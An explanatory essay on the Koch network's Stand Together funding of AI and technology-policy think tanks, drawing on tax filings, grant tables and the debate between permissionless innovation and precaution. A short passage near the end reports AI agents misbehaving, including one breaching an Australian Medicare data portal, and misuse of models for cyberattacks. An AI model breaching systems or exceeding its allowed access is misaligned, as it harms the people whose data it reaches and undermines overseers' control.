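# Stand Together and the Koch network's funding of AI and technology policy

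## What Stand Together is and how money moves through it

Stand Together is a network of American foundations, charities and political groups that the industrialist Charles Koch and his associates founded or lead. Many people still call it the Koch network. Most of its money goes to causes outside technology, such as schools, anti-poverty charities and university research. But it also funds think tanks that want companies to be free to develop artificial intelligence without first getting the government's permission, and its political group, Americans for Prosperity (AFP), makes the same case to lawmakers. This often puts the network at odds with groups that want to impose legal duties on developers of the most capable AI models because of the severe harm those models might do.

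### From donor seminars to Stand Together

Charles Koch ran Koch Industries, the family company, for more than half a century. In Stand Together's *Frequently asked questions with Charles Koch and Brian Hooks* (2020), he dates his educational philanthropy to 1963 and the founding of the organization that became Stand Together to 2003. That year he began gathering wealthy donors at private seminars to pool their giving. By 2020, according to Hooks, the network's chief executive, it had tens of thousands of contributors, about 700 of whom gave most of the money. Hooks said around 70 percent of spending went to education and community work and about a third to public policy, including roughly 10 percent of the total for elections. These are the network's own rounded figures, and they add up to slightly more than 100 percent.

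The network has been called Stand Together since 2019. *The Koch political network has given itself a new job* (Brody, January 2020) described Stand Together as the umbrella name for the whole network.

Another name change matters more for reading the tax records. The Charles Koch Institute used to make policy grants. Stand Together Trust told readers of its education newsletter that this grantmaking became Stand Together Trust on January 1st, while the Institute's educational programs went to Stand Together Fellowships. The newsletter doesn't give the year, but it was probably 2022. ProPublica's *Stand Together Trust* page, which extracts figures from the charity's returns, shows no salaries for 2021 and $1.8 million for 2022. Spending doubled between those years.

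### Similar names, separate bodies

"Stand Together Trust" is the trade name of a charity legally named The Seminar Network, Inc., so a search under one name can miss records under the other. Stand Together Trust says Charles Koch founded it. He sat on its board through 2021, and his son Chase is still a director.

Several other bodies have names close enough to cause mistakes, and the law treats them quite differently.

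| Body | Legal form | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Charles Koch Foundation, Charles Koch Charitable Fund | Private foundations | Make charitable grants; no campaigning, and lobbying is in effect off limits |
| Stand Together Trust, Stand Together Foundation, AFP Foundation | Public charities | Make grants, publish research, educate; limited lobbying, no campaigning |
| Stand Together Fellowships | Charity with the tax status of a school | Run educational programs, under the same limits |
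| Americans for Prosperity | Social welfare group, 501(c)(4) | Lobby without limit; campaign, so long as that is not its main activity |
| Stand Together Chamber of Commerce | Business league, 501(c)(6) | Collect dues from members; lobby and campaign on similar terms |
| AFP Action | Political committee | Spend on elections; must name its donors |

These organizations fall into two groups, as their Form 990s show. Form 990s are the yearly public returns on which US nonprofits list their grants and related organizations. Stand Together Trust's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists ten related nonprofits and names Stand Together Fellowships as the controlling entity of the other nine, including the Charles Koch Foundation and Stand Together Foundation. The Chamber of Commerce heads the political group and controls AFP Foundation, which in turn controls AFP. Neither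 the Trust nor the Chamber lists the other as a related organization.

There is good evidence that the Trust and the Chamber are under common management. Both have offices at 4201 Wilson Boulevard in Arlington, Virginia. Hooks is a director of the Trust and in 2023 was also chairman and chief executive of the Chamber. Derek Johnson, the Trust's executive director, drew no pay from the Trust that year but earned more than $600,000 as a senior vice president of the Chamber. Henrich Heuer has been treasurer of both. In 2024 the Trust paid the Chamber $1.3 million for administrative services. None of this is evidence that charitable money paid for politics, since a charity may buy office services from a business league at a fair price.

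### One year of the Trust's money

The Trust took in $172.6 million in 2024. Contributions made up $152.8 million of that, and most of the rest came from asset sales, rent and investment income.

Nearly three-quarters of the contributions came from inside the network. The Charles Koch Charitable Fund gave $63 million and Stand Together Foundation gave $50 million. All other donors together gave $39.8 million.

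The Trust gave $132.0 million to organizations in the United States. According to the return, 222 recipients got more than $5,000 each, and all but three of them were charities or public bodies. The Trust gave another $371,690 to 101 individuals for educational programs and $80,000 to a single organization in Canada or Mexico. Staff cost $5.7 million and other expenses came to $20.5 million. Total expenses were $158.7 million, about 83% of which went to grants. Separately, the Trust invested $25.7 million in two investment partnerships that it controls, one of them an AI venture fund.

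Adding up the grants of every Koch body overstates the total because it counts some dollars twice when they move within the network. The $50 million from Stand Together Foundation is a grant on the Foundation's books and income on the Trust's, and the Trust can then grant it out again. The Trust also gave Stand Together Foundation $500,000 in the same year.

Over a longer period, the Trust's spending has grown quickly.

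| Year | Revenue | Total expenses | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $278.7 million | $60.6 million | $356.9 million |
| 2022 | $63.9 million | $124.2 million | $329.1 million |
| 2023 | $58.7 million | $157.4 million | $237.7 million |
| 2024 | $172.6 million | $158.7 million | $232.2 million |

The Trust's expenses in 2024 were 2.6 times those of 2021. Some of that growth is probably grantmaking it took over from the Charles Koch Institute rather than new spending. Nearly all of the increase had happened by 2023, so these totals don't show a surge in 2024, when state and federal fights over AI law were intensifying.

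The Trust raised a very large sum in 2021 and spent well over its revenue in the next two years. A grant may therefore come from money donated several years earlier, so comparing the lists of 2024 donors and grantees can't establish whose money went to whom.

### Who may lobby, and with whose money

In its award letters, the Trust forbids grantees to use grant money for lobbying or political purposes, and it may require them to report on the work the money supported. The Trust reported no lobbying of its own, since its tax return has no Schedule C, the attachment on which charities report lobbying.

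The condition applies only to the grant money, so the grantee may still lobby with other funds, within the limits that apply to charities. The return commonly lists a grant's purpose as "General Operating," which means the grantee may spend it on any of its charitable work. A think tank that covers its rent with a general operating grant has more of its other money free for lobbying. Tax law also does not treat most policy research as lobbying, even when the author reaches a firm conclusion about a bill. A charity can therefore do a great deal to shape a debate over legislation without breaking the terms of its award letter.

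AFP has much more freedom and a different funder. In its 2023 IRS *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, the Chamber of Commerce reported $207 million in membership dues and a payment of $130 million to AFP for general operating support, about four-fifths of everything the Chamber gave away that year. It also reported $24 million of services performed for AFP. The Chamber is therefore a very large funder of AFP, but these figures don't show its share of AFP's income, because AFP also raises money elsewhere. They also cover a different year from the Trust figures above, so the two sets should not be added together.

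The Chamber gave another $25 million to AFP Action, a super PAC, or political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate that spending with candidates. AFP Action has since become a major spender, with receipts of $115.3 million for the 2026 elections through October 14, according to PaidForPolitics' *Who funds Americans for Prosperity Action, INC. (AFP Action)*, a page compiled from federal election filings. The biggest donors were Koch Inc., as Koch Industries now calls itself, and Stand Together Inc. By November 20 the committee had reported $104.9 million of outside spending, all of it for Republicans or against Democrats. This is hard to reconcile with Stand Together's 2020 account, which presented AFP Action's support for candidates of both parties as proof that the network had given up partisanship.

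### What the filings hide

The largest gap is the names of outside donors. Nonprofits of these kinds may withhold their Form 990's schedule of contributors from the public, and both the Trust and the Chamber did. The public filings therefore don't show who gave the Trust the $39.8 million it received from outside the network in 2024, including three gifts of property worth $8.2 million in total, or who paid the Chamber $207 million in dues.

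Even the money from inside the network is only partly traceable. The Charles Koch Charitable Fund is a private foundation and must disclose its contributors, so a reader can trace its $63 million back another step. Stand Together Foundation is a public charity whose donor list is also withheld, so a reader can't trace its $50 million in the same way.

The Trust's tax return gives some indication of how concentrated its funding is. To remain a public charity, the Trust must calculate how much of its support comes from very large private donors. It counts the amount by which each donor's gifts exceed 2 percent of its total support over five years, a threshold of about $13.5 million for 2020 to 2024. The combined excess was $273.3 million, out of $664.0 million in contributions, so at least two-fifths of the money came from donors who each gave more than $13.5 million. The Charles Koch Charitable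 Fund must be among them. The Trust's public support was still 57.8 percent, well above the one-third the law requires.

Election law is stricter and requires AFP Action to name its donors, but those donors can be other nonprofits. "Stand Together Inc." is probably the Chamber of Commerce, which does business as Stand Together. If so, the money can't be traced past the Chamber, whose members are undisclosed.

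Neither return has a line for technology policy, and when a think tank works on ten subjects, the size of a general operating grant does not show how much of it paid for AI work. Any single figure for "Koch spending on AI policy" is therefore an estimate. The returns are also slow to appear. The Chamber's return for 2023 is dated November 10, 2024, long after the legislative fights of 2023 had ended.

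### Technology policy before the AI boom

The network's interest in technology policy predates the current debate over AI. In January 2020, almost three years before the release of ChatGPT, Stand Together published a set of principles for technology companies. At the time, the industry was under attack in Washington over privacy, market power and political misinformation.

According to the principles, companies should be responsible stewards of the data they collect, publish clear policies on its use and be open about problems. They should also, as Brody reported, defend free speech, refuse warrantless surveillance, keep governments out of encrypted devices, push back on regulation and embrace emerging technologies. Jesse Blumenthal, Stand Together's vice president for technology and innovation, praised Facebook for declining to fact-check political advertisements and Apple for resisting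 a "back door" into iPhones.

The principles also called for companies to stop seeking special deals from government and to stop using regulation or antitrust law against their competitors. Blumenthal criticized Yelp for its long campaign against Google, and Google for helping to win the 2015 net neutrality rules, which regulated broadband providers. "That's just corporate welfare," he said.

Some companies and trade groups were arguing that the industry should accept light regulation of privacy and AI to head off heavier rules. Blumenthal rejected such proposals, arguing that they conceded too much. So the network was already opposing even mild new rules for AI when parts of the industry were ready to accept them.

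The network held this position before most of today's AI companies had much to protect, which counts against the common suspicion that it opposes AI rules as a favor to them. It was also less willing to accept rules than some of the businesses that stood to gain. But the Koch family did have a financial interest in technology by then. Brody noted that Chase Koch was investing in technology start-ups to diversify the family business, and a Stand Together spokesman said he wanted to help shape the network's vision on issues including tech. A few months later, Stand Together maintained that it opposes every policy that would create special favors for a business, including its donors' businesses. That promise doesn't rule out supporting a general absence of regulation, which favors no company by name but can still be worth a great deal to an investor in the field.

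## The case for permissionless innovation, and the case against it for AI

The policy analyst Adam Thierer has given the fullest statement of the thinking behind the network's technology policy. The Institute for Policy Innovation's *Permissionless Innovation vs. the Precautionary Principle* credits him with popularizing the term "permissionless innovation", though he didn't coin it. Thierer wrote his book on the subject at the Mercatus Center, a George Mason University research center that the network has long funded. He now works at the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank.

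In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2016) asks whether inventors must get officials' approval before they develop and release something new, which he calls the "permission question." He answers that by default they should not have to. In his view, society can deal with problems as they appear, and anyone who wants to restrict an invention beforehand must make a compelling case that it will do serious harm. The rival view is the precautionary principle, under which, as Thierer defines it, government holds an invention back until its developers prove that it will harm no one. The two principles therefore differ mainly in which side bears the burden of proof and so loses when the evidence is thin.

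Few products could pass the precautionary test as Thierer words it, but its supporters usually ask for less. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) describes the precautionary principle as the idea that governments should act against potentially catastrophic risks without waiting for scientific certainty. In a blog post, *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything?* (2017), Thierer granted that the principle comes in many versions. He also admitted that neither side has a widely shared definition of technological harm, which makes it harder to apply a policy of waiting until someone has shown harm.

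### The steps of the argument

The case for permissionless innovation starts from the premise that nobody can list in advance what people will do with a new technology, so societies learn by trying things and fixing what goes wrong. A requirement for prior approval cuts that learning short. Its harms are hard to see because, while a patient injured by a bad product can complain, nobody knows to complain about a product that never reached the market. Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, counts lost products, higher prices and fewer jobs among these hidden harms. His book gives the example of 23andMe, a genetic-testing company that the Food and Drug Administration ordered in 2013 to stop marketing health information with its $99 home kit.

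Rules meant to restrain powerful companies can also protect them from competitors, because compliance costs are harder for start-ups to bear. A large company can spread its legal costs over billions of dollars in revenue, while a start-up may have to choose between hiring a lawyer and hiring an engineer.

Existing law already covers many harms. Fraud law applies to people who commit fraud with a chatbot, employers who discriminate with software can violate civil rights law, and people can sue over defective products. Even the Carnegie Endowment (2025), in a paper proposing new rules for AI developers, notes that many foreseeable abuses of AI are already illegal. Thierer concludes that governments should enforce existing law against harms that actually occur, and restrict a technology in advance only after a rigorous cost-benefit analysis.

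### Rules on uses or rules on models

In March 2025 the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, applied this reasoning to AI in a submission to the Trump administration for its forthcoming AI Action Plan. Neil Chilson, one of the two authors, had previously worked at Stand Together and the Charles Koch Institute, according to *Neil Chilson*, a profile by the International Center for Law & Economics.

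Chilson and Smith (2025), in *Comment on Request for Information*, argued that the law should govern how AI models are used, because the models are general-purpose software and pose "no inherent consumer risks until applied to specific purposes." Under their approach, the health regulator would oversee an AI medical device and the highway safety agency would oversee a self-driving car, but neither would have power over the company that built the underlying model.

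They reason that a developer doesn't control what others build with its model. If courts hold it liable anyway, they argue, it will restrict the model too heavily and make it avoid controversial subjects, and small and open-source developers will suffer most. Chilson and Smith pointed to New York's deepfake law, which targets people who make and spread harmful images rather than companies that make image generators. They suggested that Congress override restrictive state laws and limit developers' liability for damage that third parties do with their models.

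The many possible uses of a general-purpose model can also be an argument for regulating the model itself. Jeremie Harris, who advises governments on AI security, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that nobody can count those uses, so regulating them one at a time won't work. In the testimony, reproduced on openparliament.ca, he accepted rules on applications for ordinary risks but said the most extreme risks require regulating the model.

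This division makes sense because an employment regulator can find bias in hiring software, but no sector regulator supervises a person trying to make a pathogen at home. Some writers who favor focusing on how AI is used now allow for oversight of models too. In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, Howell (2026) says that managing risk in the industries that use AI is as important as managing it in the most capable models, known as frontier models.

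The Carnegie Endowment offers a third option, which is to regulate large AI developers rather than models or uses. This also makes the argument about start-ups much weaker, since a law that covers only the largest companies puts few direct costs on small ones.

### One release under both principles

Suppose a developer is about to release a general-purpose model, and tests suggest but do not prove that it could help someone with little training make a biological weapon. In their plain forms, the two principles would require the following.

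| Stage | Permissionless innovation | Precautionary principle |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | The developer may release the model unless someone makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm. Testing and safeguards are voluntary. | The developer must show that the model is safe enough, or hold it back. |
| After release | Police and regulators enforce existing law against people who misuse the model. | The developer also keeps watching for danger, reports it, and withdraws the model if its evidence of safety no longer holds. |
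| After harm | Prosecutors charge the attacker, victims sue under existing law, and legislators consider a narrow new rule. | The same remedies apply, along with penalties if the developer broke the conditions of release. Regulators recheck similar models. |

Thierer's position is less rigid than the one in the middle column. He writes that permissionless innovation "is not an absolutist position" and accepts that governments restrict uranium and bazookas. He would allow at least a light form of precaution where harm is tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. An engineered epidemic could meet all four conditions.

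But another test on Thierer's checklist is whether the harm is "highly probable", and this can conflict with his test of comparing benefits and costs. Suppose, hypothetically, that the release has a 1 percent chance of leading to an attack that kills a million people. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths, which any serious comparison of benefits and costs would have to count. Yet a 1 percent chance isn't highly probable, so on a strict reading the checklist counts against precaution. Thierer recommends both tests, but for the rare disasters that most worry safety-focused groups, whether precaution is justified depends largely on which test is used.

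The Abundance Institute's version also leaves victims with less recourse. Thierer relies on courts to punish and deter harm, but a law like the one Chilson and Smith suggested could shield the developer here because the attacker is a third party. Victims would then have a claim mainly against the attacker, who couldn't come close to compensating them. Chilson and Smith never discuss biological weapons, so they may not have meant their proposal to cover such attacks.

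The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, falls between the two positions. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, explains that government-licensed private verifiers would judge whether a very large developer has an adequate plan for reducing catastrophic risk. The developer could then release its model without asking permission. It would have to report critical safety incidents, which include loss of control over a model as well as catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to suspend a model, according to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety-focused advocacy group, objects that the decision to release a dangerous model would still belong to a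 company with a strong incentive to release it.

### When correction comes too late

The main objection, which Thierer quotes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is that "[o]ur approach to existential risks cannot be one of trial-and-error". People can learn from a mistake only if someone survives it, and correcting one takes time. A developer can't recall the copies of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) after publishing them, and a contagious disease may cross borders before anyone identifies its source.

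Liability has limits too. A company worth $10 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can lose at most 1 percent of that amount, so it has too little reason to prevent the accident, even if courts work perfectly. Winter and Bullock argue more generally that markets handle such risks badly because the people who create them don't bear most of the cost.

Thierer answers that human beings have proved remarkably resilient. The record is reassuring for natural dangers. *Managing existential risks from Emerging Technologies* shows that if nature had a 1 in 500 chance of wiping out humanity each century, the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries would be (1 − 1/500)^2,000, or under 2 percent. Since people are still here, the natural risk is probably lower than that. No such record exists for dangers that people create. Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for less than a century and has come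 close to disaster in that time.

### Delay, forecasts and state power

Defenders of permissionless innovation reply that caution can also kill, because delaying a model may delay a medicine or a defense against the attack that regulators fear. In September 2026, Thierer and Nicholas Thielman made an economic version of this argument against a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development indefinitely. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) cites a projection of $10.3 trillion in AI investment between 2025 and 2032.

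That is a good reason to be wary of an indefinite pause, but it has little bearing on a month of extra testing for one model. Kahn (2026) observes in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* that many industries thrive under safety regulation. He also reports in the same newsletter that OpenAI paused training for two weeks after a hack involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

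Another reply is that predictions of catastrophe are poor evidence. In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in Reason, Chilson complained that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, support an extraordinary claim with thought experiments. The criticism has some force against near-certain forecasts of extinction, but less against the biological example, which needs only a dangerous person and a helpful model. If forecasts are unreliable, so are forecasts that all will be well. In an interview for AEI's *Regulating AI*, Howell called uncertainty "a two-sided thing" while defending the gains that come from taking risks, but the other side includes the losses.

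The danger of concentrated state power is, to my mind, a weightier answer than either of these.

By his own account, Thierer said at a public event that government control over computing is a "very real existential risk" that policymakers may be creating to avoid a hypothetical one. In his 2023 study, he argues that most countries wouldn't agree to a global ban and that enforcing one would take intrusive surveillance, because software crosses borders more easily than uranium does. Bostrom also rejects a general halt to technology and favors limited restraints on the most dangerous work. Thierer's argument is therefore strongest against worldwide controls and much weaker against a domestic law with published standards and a right of appeal.

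### What happened in 2025 and 2026

The fear of arbitrary power soon gained some support. On June 12, 2026, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic cut off all its customers to comply. Access to Fable 5 returned about two weeks later (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). In *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?*, Chilson and Thierer condemned the order as unexplained and arbitrary.

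They also asked Congress for "a balanced statutory framework for frontier model safety", though both are leading advocates of permissionless innovation. The request is less of a change than it seems, since Chilson and Smith had already floated a set of light-touch practices that would exempt model developers from other rules. LawAI, a think tank that favors frontier AI legislation, drew much the same lesson, that officials without a suitable statute had still intervened by improvising with powers designed for something else.

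Other evidence favors the safety side. The Civitas Institute reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that an attacker with little skill could use Mythos or OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 to carry out extensive cyberattacks. The mechanism is the same as in the biological example, although damage to computer systems is usually easier to repair than harm to people.

Developers have also disclosed problems with agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, October 2026). In June, one agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reported that the government didn't hear of it until September. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*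 adds that OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software.

These cases weaken the claim that a model is harmless until somebody chooses a harmful use for it. They also show a practical problem with acting only on demonstrated harms, because that approach depends on somebody reporting them promptly. But the Australian prime minister called the direct effects of the breach minor, and OpenAI was able to tighten its controls afterwards, so trial and error was still workable in these cases. None of them shows that a model can help cause an epidemic.

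### Facts and values

Part of the dispute is factual, and new evidence has changed some people's positions. According to Wiblin, the policy analyst Dean Ball opposed California's AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024 but supported its successor, SB 53, in 2025, after the abilities of newer models impressed him. Better evidence could also show how much a model adds to what an attacker can already learn elsewhere, or how long a safety review delays a release.

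Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that evaluations and audits for severe risks depend on methods that don't yet exist. A developer therefore can't prove that its model is safe enough, and a regulator can't prove that it is too dangerous, so whichever side bears the burden of proof loses. Where to put that burden is a question of values. It depends on how much present benefit and freedom people would give up for protection against a disaster that may never come, and on whether they fear a reckless company more than an overbearing state.

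## Which technology-policy groups the network funds

Some of the best-known advocates of permissionless innovation work for organizations that Stand Together Trust funds. In 2024 the Trust gave $5,720,600 to the Abundance Institute, where Neil Chilson heads AI policy, and $215,908 to the R Street Institute, where Adam Thierer works. These figures come from the Trust's tax return, which lists the recipient, amount and purpose of every grant over $5,000 to an American organization. Most of the grants are for general operations, so the only way to estimate the Trust's spending on technology policy is to sort the recipients by what they work on.

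### The specialists

Seven of the 2024 recipients work mainly on technology policy. The 2022 figures come from the list that Stand Together Trust (2023) filed for that year.

| Group | Main work | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance Institute | Promoting emerging technologies, mainly AI and energy | none | $5,720,600 |
| TechFreedom | Technology law, from a free-market position | $290,800 | $280,000 |
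| Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) | Civil rights and civil liberties online | none | $220,000 |
| Phoenix Center | Law and economics of communications | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Technology Policy Institute | Economic research on technology | $150,000 | $80,000 |
| Engine Foundation | Policy affecting start-ups | none | $75,000 |
| Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) | Innovation and competitiveness | none | $10,885 |
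| **Total** | | **$560,800** | **$6,506,485** |

The 2024 total is 4.9 percent of the $132.0 million the Trust gave to US organizations that year. The Abundance Institute received 88 percent of the 2024 total. The other six groups together received $785,885, which is less than the Trust gave the John Quincy Adams Society, a foreign-policy group.

The 4.9 percent figure depends on which groups count as specialists. The Foundation for Individual Rights in Education, a free-speech group, received $6.1 million in 2024 and takes positions on AI laws that affect speech. Counting it would nearly double the total, but most of its work is unrelated to AI.

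ITIF's grant probably wasn't for policy work. The return lists its purpose as "KAP" without explaining the abbreviation. It probably stands for the Koch Associate Program, which SourceWatch's *Stand Together Fellowships* includes among the programs that group used to sponsor. The Trust's return also mentions grants that let grantees' employees attend its classes, and an odd sum like $10,884.61 looks more like payment for someone's time than support for a think tank. But the Stimson Center, a foreign-policy institute, received almost $1 million under the same label, so it may cover other things too.

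### General think tanks

Other grantees work on technology alongside taxes, energy, criminal justice and much else.

| Group | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cato Institute | $1,838,162 | $1,893,492 |
| American Enterprise Institute | $666,235 | $1,330,000 |
| Reason Foundation | $1,531,365 | $1,078,846 |
| Center for Growth and Opportunity | $6,553,592 | $395,318 |
| American Legislative Exchange Council | $600,000 | $297,400 |
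| R Street Institute | $442,138 | $215,908 |
| Mercatus Center | $2,000,000 | $71,730 |
| **Total** | **$13,631,492** | **$5,282,693** |

The Trust gave the fourteen groups in both tables a total of $11.8 million in 2024, or 8.9 percent of its US grants. It is very unlikely that all of this money paid for AI work.

The 2024 figure for Mercatus, where Thierer wrote his book, is the most misleading, because it makes the network's interest in the center look negligible when other Koch bodies also fund it. DeSmog's *The Koch Network Is Pushing Trump to Accelerate AI, Documents Show* reports that Mercatus has received millions of dollars from the Charles G. Koch Charitable Foundation, now called the Charles Koch Foundation. That foundation files its own return, so its grants don't appear on the Trust's list. The Trust's grants to the George Mason University Foundation also fell, from $9.4 million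 in 2022 to about $92,000 in 2024. Another Koch body may have taken over some of these payments, so the declines don't establish that the network has lost interest in the university or Mercatus.

### Little sign of an AI surge

The specialists' total rose almost twelvefold between 2022 and 2024. Nearly all of the increase is the grant to the Abundance Institute. Given that grant's history, the increase does not necessarily reflect a rush of new money into the AI debate after ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022.

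In 2022 the Trust gave $6.6 million to the Center for Growth and Opportunity, a research center at Utah State University in Logan. By 2024 the center's grant had fallen by 94 percent. By then Chris Koopman, who helped launch the center in 2018, had founded the Abundance Institute, according to the University of Utah's *Abundance Institute brings optimistic view to U partnership*. Together the two organizations received $6.1 million from the Trust in 2024, compared with $6.6 million in 2022. The returns don't link the two grants, and the center also studies subjects other than technology. Still, because the totals are similar and Koopman helped start both organizations, the most likely explanation is that the Trust moved most of the center's money to his new institute.

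The Trust gave the fourteen groups $11.8 million in 2024, down from $14.2 million in 2022, even though its overall grants grew. Two other groups that work on technology regulation, the International Center for Law & Economics and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, received $500,000 and $120,000 respectively in 2022, but neither is on the 2024 list.

These are only two years, and the Trust made more grants in 2023 than in either of them. In July 2026, the newest return on ProPublica's page for the Trust was for 2024, so the grants it made during the 2025 fights over state AI laws were not yet public there.

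### The Abundance Institute

The move from the center, an academic body, to the institute changed what the money paid for. Koopman, a lawyer who had worked on policy in Washington and taught at George Mason University's law school, told the University of Utah that he had grown tired of observing problems and wanted to fix them. The institute's team of 12 writes for the public, visits state capitols, talks to the press, makes videos and holds events for decision-makers.

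Koopman's team believes the World Wide Web flourished in the early 1990s because governments left it alone, and the institute wants the same freedom for AI. "We advocate for the businesses, industries, and innovators that don't exist yet," Koopman said.

The institute also has a partnership with the University of Utah, which is separate from Utah State. The two plan to work on policy for new technologies, starting with AI and energy. The university offers credibility and access to researchers who have run into regulatory obstacles in their work. Koopman links AI and energy by noting that permits for a new power plant take 5 to 15 years, while AI's demand for electricity could grow much faster. This account comes from the university's own news site, which naturally presents the partnership favorably.

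Civic Intelligence, a site that compiles nonprofit filings, lists revenue of $7,096,663 for the institute in its 2024 filing. If that covers the same year as the Trust's grant, the Trust supplied about 81 percent of the institute's income. The other $1.4 million came from sources the institute doesn't have to name publicly. The institute had only $1.5 million in assets, about eleven weeks of revenue, so without the Trust's grant it would have needed to find new donors quickly or cut its staff.

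Few independent groups rely so heavily on one funder. The news site Exposed by CMD, run by a watchdog group critical of the Kochs, calculated that the Yes Every Kid Foundation got 87 percent of its $4 million budget from the Trust in 2023. That foundation's office is in the network's building. The Abundance Institute has its own address in Utah, and the Trust doesn't report it as a related organization, so the return gives no evidence that the Trust controls the institute's board. But even a legally independent group can find it very hard to lose a donor this large.

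### Grants the lists don't show

DeSmog names Stand Together Trust among the supporters of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank formerly called the Lincoln Network, but gives no year or amount. Neither of the foundation's names appears on the Trust's list for 2022 or 2024. The Trust may have made a grant in another year, or the money may have gone through an intermediary.

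The Trust's grant list names intermediaries but not the groups they pass money to, so a group's absence from the list doesn't prove that it got nothing. In 2024 the Trust gave $9.1 million, more than the seven technology specialists received, to five organizations that commonly hold money for other people's projects or pass it on to other charities: Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, National Philanthropic Trust, the Edward Charles Foundation, Greater Horizons and the Tides Center. Much of this money may have gone to schools or community work, and there is no particular reason to think that any of it paid for AI policy.

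### What a grant proves

A grant on the list proves that the Trust chose to pay an organization a certain sum in a certain year. The Trust may still disagree with some of what the organization publishes, and the organization might have published the same work without the money.

The grantees disagree too much for either assumption to be safe. CDT has pressed for legal safeguards against discrimination by automated hiring tools, while TechFreedom is generally skeptical of new technology rules and prefers to rely on existing law. The Trust gave the two groups similar amounts in 2024. It also gave $214,600 to the Carnegie Endowment, which in 2025 published a proposal to regulate large AI developers, and $400,000 to the RAND Corporation, which does a lot of research on the security risks of AI.

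The Trust probably had other reasons for these grants. Carnegie and RAND both do a great deal of work on foreign policy, and the network funds many groups in that field. CDT opposes government surveillance and defends encryption, as Stand Together did in its 2020 principles for technology companies, so the Trust may value that work despite CDT's views on AI. The Trust also had dealings with CDT before the 2024 grant. Its 2022 event page, *Center for Democracy and Technology*, features the group, which was not on that year's grant list. By 2024, the Trust was describing CDT on a similar page as a leading defender of civil rights and civil liberties in the digital age.

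In 2024 the Hewlett Foundation, a large California philanthropy with no tie to the Koch network, gave R Street $1.25 million over two years, or $625,000 a year. That annual amount is almost three times what the Trust gave R Street in 2024. Anyone who attributes R Street's views to its Koch money also has to explain why the larger Hewlett grant didn't have the opposite effect. Other Koch bodies may also have funded R Street, so this comparison may not include all its Koch money.

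Critics of the network have a better case when they argue that its money amplifies existing opinions than when they argue that it buys them. A donor can look for people who already agree with it and pay for their salaries, research assistants, travel and publicity, while people with other views go on working alone or leave the field. Legislators will then hear one side more often than they otherwise would, even if everyone involved is sincere.

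Grantees usually reply that they held their views before the money arrived, and this is often true. CDT was founded in 1994, almost two decades before the Trust. Thierer was defending permissionless innovation years before the Trust took over the network's policy grants, and Koopman had spent years on technology policy before he founded the Abundance Institute. The reply is a good answer to the charge of bribery, but it does little to answer the argument that the network chose these grantees because they already held those views.

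It is also hard to find a period in some of these careers that predates the network's funding. Thierer wrote his book at Mercatus, which the network was already funding. Koopman came to the institute from a research center that received millions from the Trust. Their views may still be entirely their own, but the network has long funded the places where they developed them.

Dean Ball's career offers evidence both for and against the Koch network's influence on AI policy. DeSmog follows him from Mercatus to the White House, where he helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and then to the Foundation for American Innovation. Its article presents this as part of the network's reach into AI policy. But working for organizations with Koch money evidently didn't stop Ball from coming to support California's SB 53, a change of mind that many of the network's allies disliked.

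Evidence of influence would be much stronger if a group had reversed its position soon after a grant or lost its funding soon after dissenting, but the two grant lists can't show whether either happened. Carnegie's grant fell by about three-quarters between 2022 and 2024, but its proposal on AI developers came out in 2025, so the proposal can't have caused the drop.

The argument about selection fits the Abundance Institute best. The Trust appears to supply most of its budget, its head of AI policy used to work for the network, and it spends its time on advocacy. Without the Trust, it would probably be much smaller and have fewer people making its case in state capitols. A grant of a little over $200,000 to CDT or R Street, which have other large sources of support, is much weaker evidence that the Trust shaped the debate.

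### AI money outside policy

The network also invests in AI through a venture fund. In 2024 the Trust put $4.5 million into Trust Ventures AI Fund LP, based in Austin, Texas, and it owns 99.79 percent of the fund. That was nearly six times what it gave to all the technology-policy specialists combined, excluding the Abundance Institute. At the end of the year the Trust's share of the fund was worth $6.3 million.

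The Trust therefore has a financial interest in the success of AI companies while it pays for arguments against regulating them. The interest is small, about 2 percent of the Trust's total assets, and any profit goes to the charity, not to Charles Koch. Koch, Inc., the family company, has a more direct interest. According to DeSmog, its real estate arm has begun building data centers in cities including Chicago, Kansas City and Atlanta, and the company expects AI to create substantial value across its businesses. These are ordinary commercial investments, and nothing in the Trust's returns connects them to its policy grants.

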